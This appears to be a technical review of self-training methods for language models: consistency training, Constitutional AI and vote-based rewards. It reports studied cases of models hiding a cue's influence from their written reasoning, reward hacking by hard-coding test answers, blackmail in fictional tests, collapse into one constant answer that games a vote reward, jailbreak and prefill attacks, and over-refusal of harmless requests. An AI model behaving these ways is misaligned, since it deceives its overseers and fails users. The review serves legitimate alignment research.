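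Training on every token position was unstable, so ACT compares activations only over the closing text that the two prompts share. This limits its use against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the harmful opening of the model's reply. The prompt before the reply is the same with or without the attack, so its activations don't differ and training has nothing to correct. When Gautam, Shah and colleagues tested these attacks, two other activation-level methods gave no meaningful protection, while BCT reduced the attacks' success to zero.

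BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally. Across four Gemma models, BCT raised the rate of resisting a wrong suggestion by 10 to 13 percentage points, and ACT by 11 to 15. Neither lowered accuracy on MMLU by more than 2.4 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already fairly resistant and improved less.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Resisted wrong suggestions | MMLU accuracy | ClearHarm jailbreaks that worked | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
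|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Targets from an older model | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% | 87.5% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

The first two columns of results come from training against sycophancy, and the last two from training against jailbreaks. BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT, but it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests that look dangerous. Irpan and colleagues attribute these refusals partly to how they selected the final model, and expect adding harmless requests to the training data would help.

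### Fresh targets and borrowed ones

As mentioned earlier, Irpan and colleagues recommend fresh targets to avoid specification staleness (outdated rules) and capability staleness (a weaker model's abilities).

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* argues that fresh targets prevent specification staleness, but does not test this. If a developer changes how the model refuses plain requests, new targets for bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) will reflect the change. A saved set of BCT targets goes out of date like any other dataset, so the developer has to regenerate them.

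The test of capability staleness for sycophancy used older targets from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training on them lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU score by 24 points. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo is a much weaker model from another company rather than an earlier snapshot of Gemini, the result shows the harm of imitating such a model but gives little evidence about how quickly a model's own targets go stale.

The jailbreak experiments are closer to an ordinary development cycle, because the older targets came from the previous generation of the same model family. Fresh targets had no consistent advantage in these experiments. On Gemma 3 4B, training on Gemma 2's responses cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 88.8% to 3.9%, while BCT, with fresh targets, cut it only to 33.7%. The older targets led to more needless refusals on that model but fewer on Gemini. MMLU accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower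 with older targets on all three models tested.

### Scoring the model's current responses

BCT shows the model good responses to imitate, but it does not correct the responses that the model itself writes under pressure. On-policy consistency training (OPCT), the method that Han and colleagues propose, does. The student answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model scores each token of that answer as if it followed the clean prompt. For token yₙ, the score is

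δₙ = log p_S(yₙ | wrapped prompt, y₁…yₙ₋₁) − log p_T(yₙ | clean prompt, y₁…yₙ₋₁),

where p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities. Averaged over the student's responses, it gives KL(student ‖ teacher). In the inflation example, if the student had to answer with a single letter, C would score ln(0.65/0.20), or about 1.2, and training would discourage it. D would score ln(0.30/0.70), or about −0.8, and training would encourage it. The responses are always current, although the teacher's weights are not.

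Han and colleagues tested three models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. On average, the models chose that answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. They chose the same answer about 5.7% of the time without the suggestion, so the suggestion itself added about 9.7 points before training, 5.5 after BCT and 2.4 after OPCT. These differences are proportionally larger than those between the raw rates.

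To test resistance to jailbreaks, they trained a separate attacker model against each defended model and allowed it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests.

| Model and training | Requests broken by the attacker | GPQA-Diamond (science) | MATH-500 | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
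| Qwen3-4B, OPCT | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, OPCT | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, OPCT | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

OPCT defended both Qwen models better than BCT did. The paper's abstract and main text give other averages for BCT, but the ranking is the same. BCT defended gpt-oss-20b perfectly, but this is weak evidence for the method because the model lost most of its other abilities. OPCT also reduced capability more than the title's "minimal capability degradation" suggests, as Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on science questions and 22 on mathematics.

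The BCT and OPCT runs also differed in more than the age of the responses. In the jailbreak runs, BCT's learning rate was ten times OPCT's, which may explain some of the damage. In the sycophancy runs, OPCT sampled four responses to every wrapped prompt, while BCT reused one response for all the wrapped versions of a question.

### Influence that the model stops mentioning

A response to a clean prompt never mentions the user's suggestion, so BCT trains the model not to write "the user thinks it is C" as well as not to answer C. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that a model can stop mentioning a cue while still following it. On questions where adding a cue, such as an argument for a wrong option, had switched the model's answer to that option, both of their models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT.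 Developers who read a model's written reasoning to see what influenced it could therefore miss the cue's effect.

Some of the fall in mentions could be an artefact of sampling only one answer per prompt. Some answers switch by chance, and these make up a larger share of switches once the cue has less influence. But the researchers' own method reduced switching on Llama 3.1 8B by a similar amount for cues outside the training data, without a significant fall in mentions.

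That method, rate matching consistency training (RMCT), compares only how often the model gives the cued answer. It samples many responses to both prompts and rewards each response to the wrapped prompt by

r = −(p_wrapped − p_clean) · (T − p_wrapped),

where each p is the share of responses that give the cued answer, and T is 1 if this response gives it and 0 if not. If the shares are 40% and 5%, a response with the cued answer earns −0.21 and any other earns +0.14. The reward does not depend on whether the response mentions the cue.

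RMCT reduced switching less than BCT on the cue used in training, but at least as much on the other cues. It was only a partial remedy, because one of the two models mentioned the training cue less often afterwards. It also needed 16,384 sampled responses, compared with 4,096 training examples for BCT.

The target p_clean comes from the current model, so it can change during training. The gap between the two rates could then close because the model's answers to clean prompts change. Imran and colleagues describe an extra reward to prevent this but did not use it in their experiments.

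### Ignoring users who are right

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports a possible case of such a change. It compares BCT, ACT, RMCT and a method that matches attention patterns on two small models. After RMCT, Gemma 2 2B answered D to 54% of questions that contained no cue. A model that favours D will seem to resist any cue that names another letter.

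All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence, because a model can match its clean-prompt answer perfectly by ignoring the user, whether or not the user is right. Even among the 239 training questions with a correct suggestion, the BCT target differed from the suggestion on 144 for Gemma and 114 for Llama. Making the targets depend on whether the suggestion was correct mostly weakened the training effect without limiting it to wrong suggestions.

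The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Every training prompt put it before the question. On Llama, ACT removed 82% of the harmful influence of suggestions placed before the answer options, but only 17% for suggestions of similar initial strength placed after them. A developer who tests only wrong suggestions placed before the question would miss both problems.

### When the model already has the fault

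Consistency training relies on the model behaving well on clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that it could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only jailbreak examples where the model refused the plain request. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tests what happens when the model starts with a fault.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, deliberately trained faults into 108 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some learned reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task, for instance by hard-coding the answers to tests. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow subject such as risky financial advice leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere. The remaining models were sycophantic or relied on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

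The researchers then applied seven consistency methods: BCT, ACT, choosing the answer the model was most confident in, choosing among answers from different sampling procedures, keeping answers that agreed across formats, self-refinement, and self-rewarding.

| Fault | Runs in which it fell, all methods | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
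| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Misleading pattern | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

The sycophancy result appears to contradict Irpan and colleagues. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already so sycophantic that they often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their example, in which the clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor and offers no opinion to agree with.

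Their version of BCT also differs from the original. It matches next-token probabilities over the text that the two prompts share at the end, and it recomputes the targets at every step. The two prompts in the sycophancy example end in entirely different words, so there may be little to match. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original BCT, but it still shows that a consistency method can make a fault worse.

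The effect of consistency training also depended on the starting model. In a comparison of Llama models, it raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base models, which have had no training as assistants, but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned versions.

### What choosing the highest-scored answer can explain

Several of these methods sample k answers to a prompt, score them and train on the highest-scored one. Africa and Mani proved when this makes a fault more common. Let S(Y) be the score of an answer Y, let M(Y) be 1 if the answer shows the fault and 0 if not, and let Y* be the highest-scored of k independent answers. Define

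η(s) = P(M(Y) = 1 | S(Y) = s),

the chance that an answer with score s shows the fault. If η never falls as s rises, then

P(M(Y*) = 1) ≥ P(M(Y) = 1),

and the left-hand side never falls as k grows. In words, choosing the highest-scored answer amplifies a fault when higher scores go with more of it. If higher scores go with less of it, the same choice suppresses the fault.

The proof relies on the best of several scores tending to be higher than a single score. Suppose half of all answers score high and half score low, and the fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones. A single answer then shows the fault 50% of the time. The best of three shows it 57.5% of the time, because at least one of the three scores high in seven cases out of eight. With more samples, the figure approaches 60% but never exceeds it.

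This mechanism explained little of the results. In most cases, the fault rate differed by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, too little to account for the largest changes. Even without selection, when the researchers took just one answer per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, reward hacking fell by 17 points with the confidence method and 22 with self-rewarding.

Africa and Mani think the main cause is distribution shift, meaning that the training answers as a whole differ from what the model would normally write. They base this mostly on ruling out other explanations, and they leave the full causal explanation open. As a control, they fine-tuned models on their own single most likely answers, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of those runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, similar to the results with the consistency methods. This control cannot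 rule out the possibility that further fine-tuning of any kind partly removes a recently learned fault.

Sycophancy, by contrast, fell by 0.7 points in the control but rose by 4.2 points with the confidence method and 7.8 with self-refinement, so choosing or rewriting answers seems to contribute to the increase. Using a separate reward model to choose the answers also increased sycophancy, so the problem is not limited to models that score themselves.

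The researchers suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that take a stable form and weakens those that vary. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. They also found that the training made models more compliant with harmful requests, which was not one of the four faults. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures this compliance from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

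## Self-critique against a written constitution

Consistency training needs a clean prompt on which the model already behaves well. For some requests, no such prompt exists, because the model gives a harmful answer even when a user asks plainly. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, the model criticises its harmful answer using a principle from a written list, called the constitution, and then rewrites the answer. The rewritten answer becomes a training target.

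Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out in *Constitutional AI* to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful responses. They still used human judgements of helpfulness, so the written principles replaced only the human feedback on harmlessness.

### The 2022 pipeline

The process starts with a "helpful" model, which reinforcement learning has trained to satisfy users but not to avoid harm. It then runs as follows:

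1. **Respond.** The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour.
2. **Critique.** The program draws one of 16 principles at random and asks the same model to criticise its answer.
3. **Revise.** The model rewrites the answer in light of the critique.
4. **Repeat.** The model critiques and revises four times in all, with a newly drawn principle each time.
5. **Fine-tune.** A pretrained model, which has had no training as an assistant, learns to produce the revisions. It also trains on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests, so that it stays useful. The result is SL-CAI (SL for supervised learning).
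6. **Compare.** SL-CAI writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model picks the less harmful one according to a randomly drawn principle.
7. **Train a preference model.** This reward model learns from the AI's comparisons of harmlessness and from people's comparisons of helpfulness.
8. **Optimise.** Reinforcement learning trains SL-CAI to score well with the preference model, which produces the final model, RL-CAI.

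| Stage | Copy that produces the target | Copy that learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on revisions | The helpful model | A pretrained model, which becomes SL-CAI |
| Training the preference model | SL-CAI writes the responses and the feedback model compares them | The preference model |
| Reinforcement learning | The preference model | SL-CAI, which becomes RL-CAI |

The first stage produced about 731,000 revisions from 182,831 harmful prompts. The feedback model was usually a pretrained model, but the researchers used the helpful model when they wanted step-by-step reasoning before each judgment. Human testers rated RL-CAI more harmless than models trained with human labels for harm, and RL-CAI rarely gave evasive answers.

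### One request, from draft to target

In an example from the paper, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which the researchers note is made up. When asked how this response is harmful, the model writes that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. When asked to remove the harmful content, it advises against the hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy, and warns that it could lead to legal trouble.

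The training example contains only the user's request and this last answer. As in context distillation, it omits the text that improved the answer, in this case the principle and the critique, so the student learns to give the improved answer immediately.

In the comparison stage, the feedback model reads two responses, A and B, and the program records the probability the model gives to each letter. The two probabilities are then scaled to sum to 1, so 0.12 and 0.36 would become a label of 25% for A and 75% for B. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than labels that simply picked one response.

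With step-by-step reasoning, the feedback model's probabilities were all close to 0% or 100%, so "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" limited them to between 40% and 60%. A standard preference model converts a difference in score, d, into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d). By our calculation, a 99% label requires a score difference of 4.6, while a 60% label requires only 0.41. Without the limit, the final model learned to give more extreme responses.

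### Why the student does not rewrite its own targets

The paper's abstract describes fine-tuning "the original model" on the revisions, but its methods section specifies a pretrained model, not the helpful model that wrote them. In the 2022 pipeline, the pretrained model being fine-tuned (the student) never writes revisions, so nothing it learns can change its training targets. Those targets depend on a closely related model and would be the same for any student. If the helpful model had instead trained on its own revisions and then written the next batch, any quirk in its critiques could have affected both the next drafts and the next critiques.

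Even with this separation, the student will copy any errors in the revisions. The helpful model also began as a pretrained model, so the two copies probably miss many of the same errors.

Reinforcement learning is more exposed because the policy gradually moves away from the responses on which the preference model was trained. Bai and colleagues generated those response pairs with SL-CAI, the model from which reinforcement learning starts, to try to keep the policy's responses close to the training data, at least early on. Some over-trained models still responded too harshly, and some told nearly everyone who sent a harmful prompt "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

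A developer would create a full feedback loop by using the final model to write drafts and critiques for another round.

### What to regenerate after a change

A new constitution causes what Irpan and colleagues call specification staleness, and a better model causes capability staleness. The table is our own reading of what each change would require in the 2022 pipeline.

| What changes | What the developer can keep | What the developer must redo |
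|---|---|---|
| Principles for comparisons only | Prompts, drafts, revisions, SL-CAI and its response pairs | Comparison labels, preference model, reinforcement learning |
| Principles for critiques | Prompts and first drafts | Critiques, revisions and every later step |
| The model | Prompts and principles | First drafts and every later step |
| The model and the principles | Prompts | Everything else |

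In every case the developer could reuse the human comparisons of helpfulness, although these judge the responses of older models.

Changing one principle makes only some of the revisions out of date. If each prompt's revisions use four independent random draws from 16 principles, the chance that they used a given principle is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23%. A developer who recorded which principles were drawn could redo only the affected revisions, but would still have to repeat the training.

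If the model improves and the constitution stays the same, the old revisions still follow the constitution, but a better critic might find harms that the old one missed. *Living constitutions* (2026), which applies constitutional theory to AI, notes that the ability of the model giving AI feedback limits the quality of that feedback. It also asks which changes to a constitution should count as ordinary amendments and which should face a higher threshold, a question the training method cannot settle.

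### When a revision improves on the draft

Training on revisions helps only if they are better than the drafts by a standard the model can apply. Suppose a share p of the drafts is acceptable, revision fixes a share f of the bad ones, and it spoils a share h of the good ones. The acceptable share after revision is

p · (1 − h) + (1 − p) · f,

which is higher than p only if

p < f / (f + h).

Revision is therefore safest when most drafts are bad. Most were bad in Bai and colleagues' 2022 experiments, where a model with no training against harm answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. This may be why the method worked despite poor critiques. Their 52-billion-parameter model often made inaccurate or exaggerated criticisms, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts. Large models did about as well when they revised their drafts without writing a critique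 first, while small models benefited from writing one.

The same formula implies that revision becomes riskier as a model improves. If revision fixes 80% of bad drafts and spoils 20% of good ones, it stops helping once 80% of drafts are good. A developer who repeats the process with a better model therefore also needs a more careful critic.

A revision can also be better by one standard and worse by another. In the 2022 experiments, harmlessness scores rose with each revision, but helpfulness scores fell. *Reflect* (2026), which tests ways of following a constitution without further training, reports that a self-refining model sometimes criticised its answers by principles other than those it was given, probably ones it had learned in earlier training. In those cases, the written constitution no longer provides an external signal.

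### Can models correct themselves without outside help?

Results from 2026 are more encouraging than earlier ones, but they depend heavily on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revisit their answers without tools, answer keys or human comments. The table shows four of their results. We calculated the last two columns from the shares of answers that changed.

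| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas (SAT) | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert multiple choice (HLE) | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning multiple choice (BBEH) | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, other reasoning questions (BBEH) | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |

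The SAT task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, and revision removed an average of 66% of the five models' errors. Revision also tended to help more on the BBEH question types whose answers were easier to check.

The DeepSeek model's rise in accuracy is much less reassuring than it seems. The model abandoned 63% of its correct answers, and its accuracy rose only because it had so many wrong answers to fix. At the same rates of abandoning correct answers and fixing wrong ones, a model that started with 30% accuracy would fall to about 23%.

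Asking for a revision can also lead a model to change an answer that was fine. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The prompts in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) might help prevent this. The critique prompt asks for a list of required changes, and the revision prompt tells the model to use only that critique.

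Constitutional training usually involves open-ended writing, which Stav and colleagues did not test. The best evidence on it comes from slightly older models. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including essays and legal questions, and graded the answers against checklists. Over five turns of unguided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose 1.8 points to only 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When told which checklist items they had missed, most of the large models scored above 90%, so they could evidently make the corrections but had trouble finding what to correct.

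A constitutional principle gives some of this missing help, since it specifies what kind of fault to look for, but not whether the answer has that fault or where. More specific principles may therefore work better. *Statutory AI* (2026) replaces general principles with articles of a penal code, selected by hand for each category of request. However, a request outside those categories has no articles assigned to it.

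Models may also overlook errors because the errors are their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models often had the necessary knowledge but did not use it.

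This is a reason to have a fresh copy of the model review each draft as if someone else had written it. But the benefit may be smaller than 64.5% suggests, because most of that test used planted errors. When Tsui showed models their own real mistakes as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Constitutional AI also explicitly asks for criticism, which should prompt more checking than letting a response continue. A fresh copy may still favour text in its own style.

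### The Llama 3-8B replication

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated most of the Constitutional AI process with the much smaller Llama 3-8B. The model learned instruction-following from an existing dataset, then drafted, criticised and revised its answers to harmful questions. Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 revised conversations. It then wrote pairs of responses, and GPT-4o, a stronger model from another company, chose between them. Zhang trained the final model on about 5,000 of these choices using direct preference optimisation, so there was no separate preference model.

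| Measure | Instruction-tuned baseline | After constitutional training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn (out of 10) | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn (out of 10) | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average (out of 10) | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The success rate of harmful requests fell by 40.8% in relative terms. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that Zhang used to measure helpfulness, fell by 9.8%. (The abstract attributes both results to MT-Bench, but the results section says the harmful requests came from HEx-PHI, a set designed for safety testing.)

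Some of the trained model's responses also ended in a loop. In Zhang's example, the model repeatedly invites further questions and wishes the user a great day with a smiley face. Zhang calls this model collapse and attributes it to the first stage, where many of the revisions contained repeated emojis. Zhang's explanation is that the small model overfitted to this pattern and began repeating whole sentences.

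The explanation is plausible, but Zhang did not test it by removing the emojis and retraining. If it is right, the training text was at fault, and a simple filter might have prevented the problem. "Model collapse" usually refers to decline when models train repeatedly on generated data, whereas this experiment had only one round of revisions. It is unclear whether Zhang fine-tuned the model that wrote the revisions or a fresh copy, which would matter for any later round.

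Zhang suggests that the helpfulness score is lower because the model refuses toxic questions, but the score comes from MT-Bench, which tests general conversation. Most of the drop was in the second turn, so training on single questions or the repeated endings may have contributed.

Zhang also concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. The study cannot establish this because it tested only one model, with no larger one for comparison, and did not report how often the loops occurred.

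### Character training on small open models

Later work with models of similar size got better results, although a larger model wrote much of the data. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to adopt personas, such as a loving or a sarcastic assistant. Each constitution was a list of about ten first-person statements.

A larger teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, read the constitution and wrote the preferred responses, while the student's ordinary responses served as the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself. It then trained on that text, so unlike the student in the 2022 pipeline, it learned from its own writing, though only once.

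The extra stage made the personas more stable. When a conversation began with a response from the original model, a classifier identified the intended persona in the next response with an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.79 without the self-written data. Maiya and colleagues found that the self-conversations were much more varied than the reflections and reduced the severity of model collapse. Scores on general tests mostly changed little, but a deliberately harmful persona lowered Llama's MMLU score from 67.4% to 53.9%.

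### What Anthropic has disclosed

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. According to the announcement, Anthropic's model Claude uses this constitution to create several kinds of training data for future versions of itself, including material for learning the document, relevant conversations, responses that follow it, and rankings of possible responses. A version of the document had leaked before the official release, and Willison (2026) notes that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed at that time that it was used in training.

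In May 2026, the company published a much more detailed account. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced harmful actions such as blackmail in fictional tests. One dataset contained conversations in which users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas. Claude wrote the scenarios, improved the prompts and drafted answers with instructions to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then read each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer.

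The final rewrite mattered most. A model trained on the full dataset misbehaved in about 1% of the tests, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the rewrite. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the data and was trained on it, so a model can learn from its own revisions when it writes them with better instructions than it will have in use. The experiment covered only one round and a few kinds of test, so it provides little evidence about repeated rounds.

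Grading was less effective than rewriting, although the researchers tested it on a different dataset, in which the model itself faced the dilemma. Keeping only the responses that an AI judge approved reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the company's preference model did even worse. A grader cannot reliably filter out a flaw it shares with the model it grades, and Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in these situations.

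The training data also included documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Claude drafted the documents, a new instance rewrote them, and a scoring step removed the poor ones. The rewriting prompt allowed Claude to copy a document unchanged if it was already good, which should discourage needless revision. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

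Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Because each generation of Claude helps write and rank data for the next, a fault could plausibly pass between generations. These publications do not measure how often that happens or explain how Claude's rankings become rewards. Kutasov and colleagues list keeping rewards consistent with the constitution as a problem that still needs work.

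Even the written standard is not entirely independent of the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and describes seeking feedback on the document from current models. People led the writing, but an older model's views could influence the text used to judge a newer one.

Outside evidence that the approach works is promising but indirect. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026), researchers divided the constitution into 205 rules and found that newer models trained on it broke these rules much less often than older models. The newer models presumably differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the constitution's effect.

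## Rewarding a model by its own votes and scores

A written constitution gives training a standard that comes at least partly from outside the model. Two cheaper methods don't use a constitution. Voting, as described earlier, rewards the responses that match the model's most common answer. In self-judging, the model grades its own responses, and training favors the ones with the highest grades. Both methods let a developer train on questions that nobody has answered, but they can also reward the model's mistakes.

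### How a vote becomes a reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) apply voting to mathematics. Before each update, the current model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. Solutions that end in the most common final answer earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The only change from ordinary reinforcement learning is that the vote replaces the answer key. Researchers call the method test-time reinforcement learning when the developer applies it to the same questions the model has to answer. The model trains on those questions before giving its final answers, but never sees the correct ones.

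The method relies on an older finding that a model's most common answer across many samples is right more often than a single response. Rewarding agreement with that answer should therefore teach the model to give it on the first attempt, without voting.

### One question over three updates

Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the model gives the wrong one 60% of the time and the right one 40%. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote. A simple way to represent the update is to multiply the winner's weight by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and rescale the two weights so that they sum to 1. If the winner's probability was p, it becomes

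1.65p / (1.65p + 1 − p).

| | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Other answer | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model's accuracy on this question falls from 40% to 13%. If the majority answer had been correct, accuracy would have risen from 60% to 87% by the same arithmetic. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, under a vote reward, the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

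A lucky vote could move the model toward the right answer, but only early on. In a first vote of 32 samples, the right answer would win outright about 9% of the time. After one update in the wrong direction, its chance of winning the next vote is only 0.3%. With 64 samples, its chance of winning the first vote would be 4%.

In this example, repeating the vote during training doesn't change the target, provided the developer draws enough samples. The starting model's majority answer is wrong, and every later model has the same majority answer. Repeating the vote could help only if something else changed the majority. This can happen in real training, because an update on one question also changes the model's answers to others.

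### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems, using its own votes to set the rewards, and tested it on separate mathematics competitions. With each collection, accuracy peaked at about twice that of the original model. For two of the collections, this matched the peak from training with real answers. With the third and hardest, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with real answers kept improving the model.

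The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had learned an easier way to make its answers agree, which was to write nearly random text followed by much the same final answer to every problem. If a model always answers 7, its answers to each question all match, so it earns the maximum reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in Qwen2.5-3B trained on science questions. At step 846, one problem asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about the maximum speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. Both responses earned the full reward because all the model's other answers to those problems were also 0.

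Voting can also fail because the majority answer is wrong on most problems, as in the worked example. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 0.8%. The average share of responses that agreed with the majority rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

Most of the runs in the same paper turned out better. Wang and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and reported final rather than peak accuracy. By our count, ordinary test-time voting improved accuracy in 23 of the 30 cases, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. Some improvements were tiny, such as a rise from 2.9% to 3.3%.

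The model's starting ability seems to matter a lot. In Rahman and colleagues' main experiments, only a model specialised in mathematics kept the gains from voting. Llama 3.2 3B failed at first, but voting improved it after further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer, so the fine-tuning gave the model an external signal before the voting began.

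The choice of questions also affects whether the model collapses. Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse over three passes through the data by training on the easiest third of the hard collection. They could select these problems without an answer key by measuring how strongly the model's votes agreed.

Training on a very small set of questions can also be safe. When the same researchers trained their model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its answers to each problem became nearly unanimous, and it then stopped learning because every response to a problem earned the same reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that small datasets prevent collapse. But Wang and colleagues' failed run also used only 30 problems. A small set may keep a model from giving one answer to everything, but it cannot correct majority answers that are wrong from the start.

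### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Rewarding a model by its own votes can make it more accurate than its initial majority answers, which the worked example cannot explain. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which test-time voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%. The majority answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on many problems.

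Their explanation is that each update combines the effects of a whole batch of questions on the same weights, so the model does not learn each question separately. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's responses to it. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions they analysed. The researchers estimated that the combined update would still make the correct answer more likely on 82% of those questions.

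The effect of wrong labels depends on whether their errors reinforce one another. If 100 wrong labels each push the weights one unit in the same direction, the combined push is 100 units, but if the directions are unrelated, it is only about 10 units, the square root of 100. The useful parts of the labels share a direction, so they increasingly outweigh unrelated errors as the batch grows.

Wilson and colleagues write the update from voting as

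G_vote = (1 − β) · G_key + E,

where G_key is the update that a correct answer key would have produced and E is at right angles to it. The fraction β is the part of the useful update that voting fails to deliver, and the length of E relative to G_key measures how far voting pushes the model off course.

They then tested different rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In the table, an alignment of 1 means the expected update points in the same direction as the update from the answer key, and a negative value means it points away from it.

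| Reward | Responses given the wrong reward | Alignment with the answer key |
|---|---|---|
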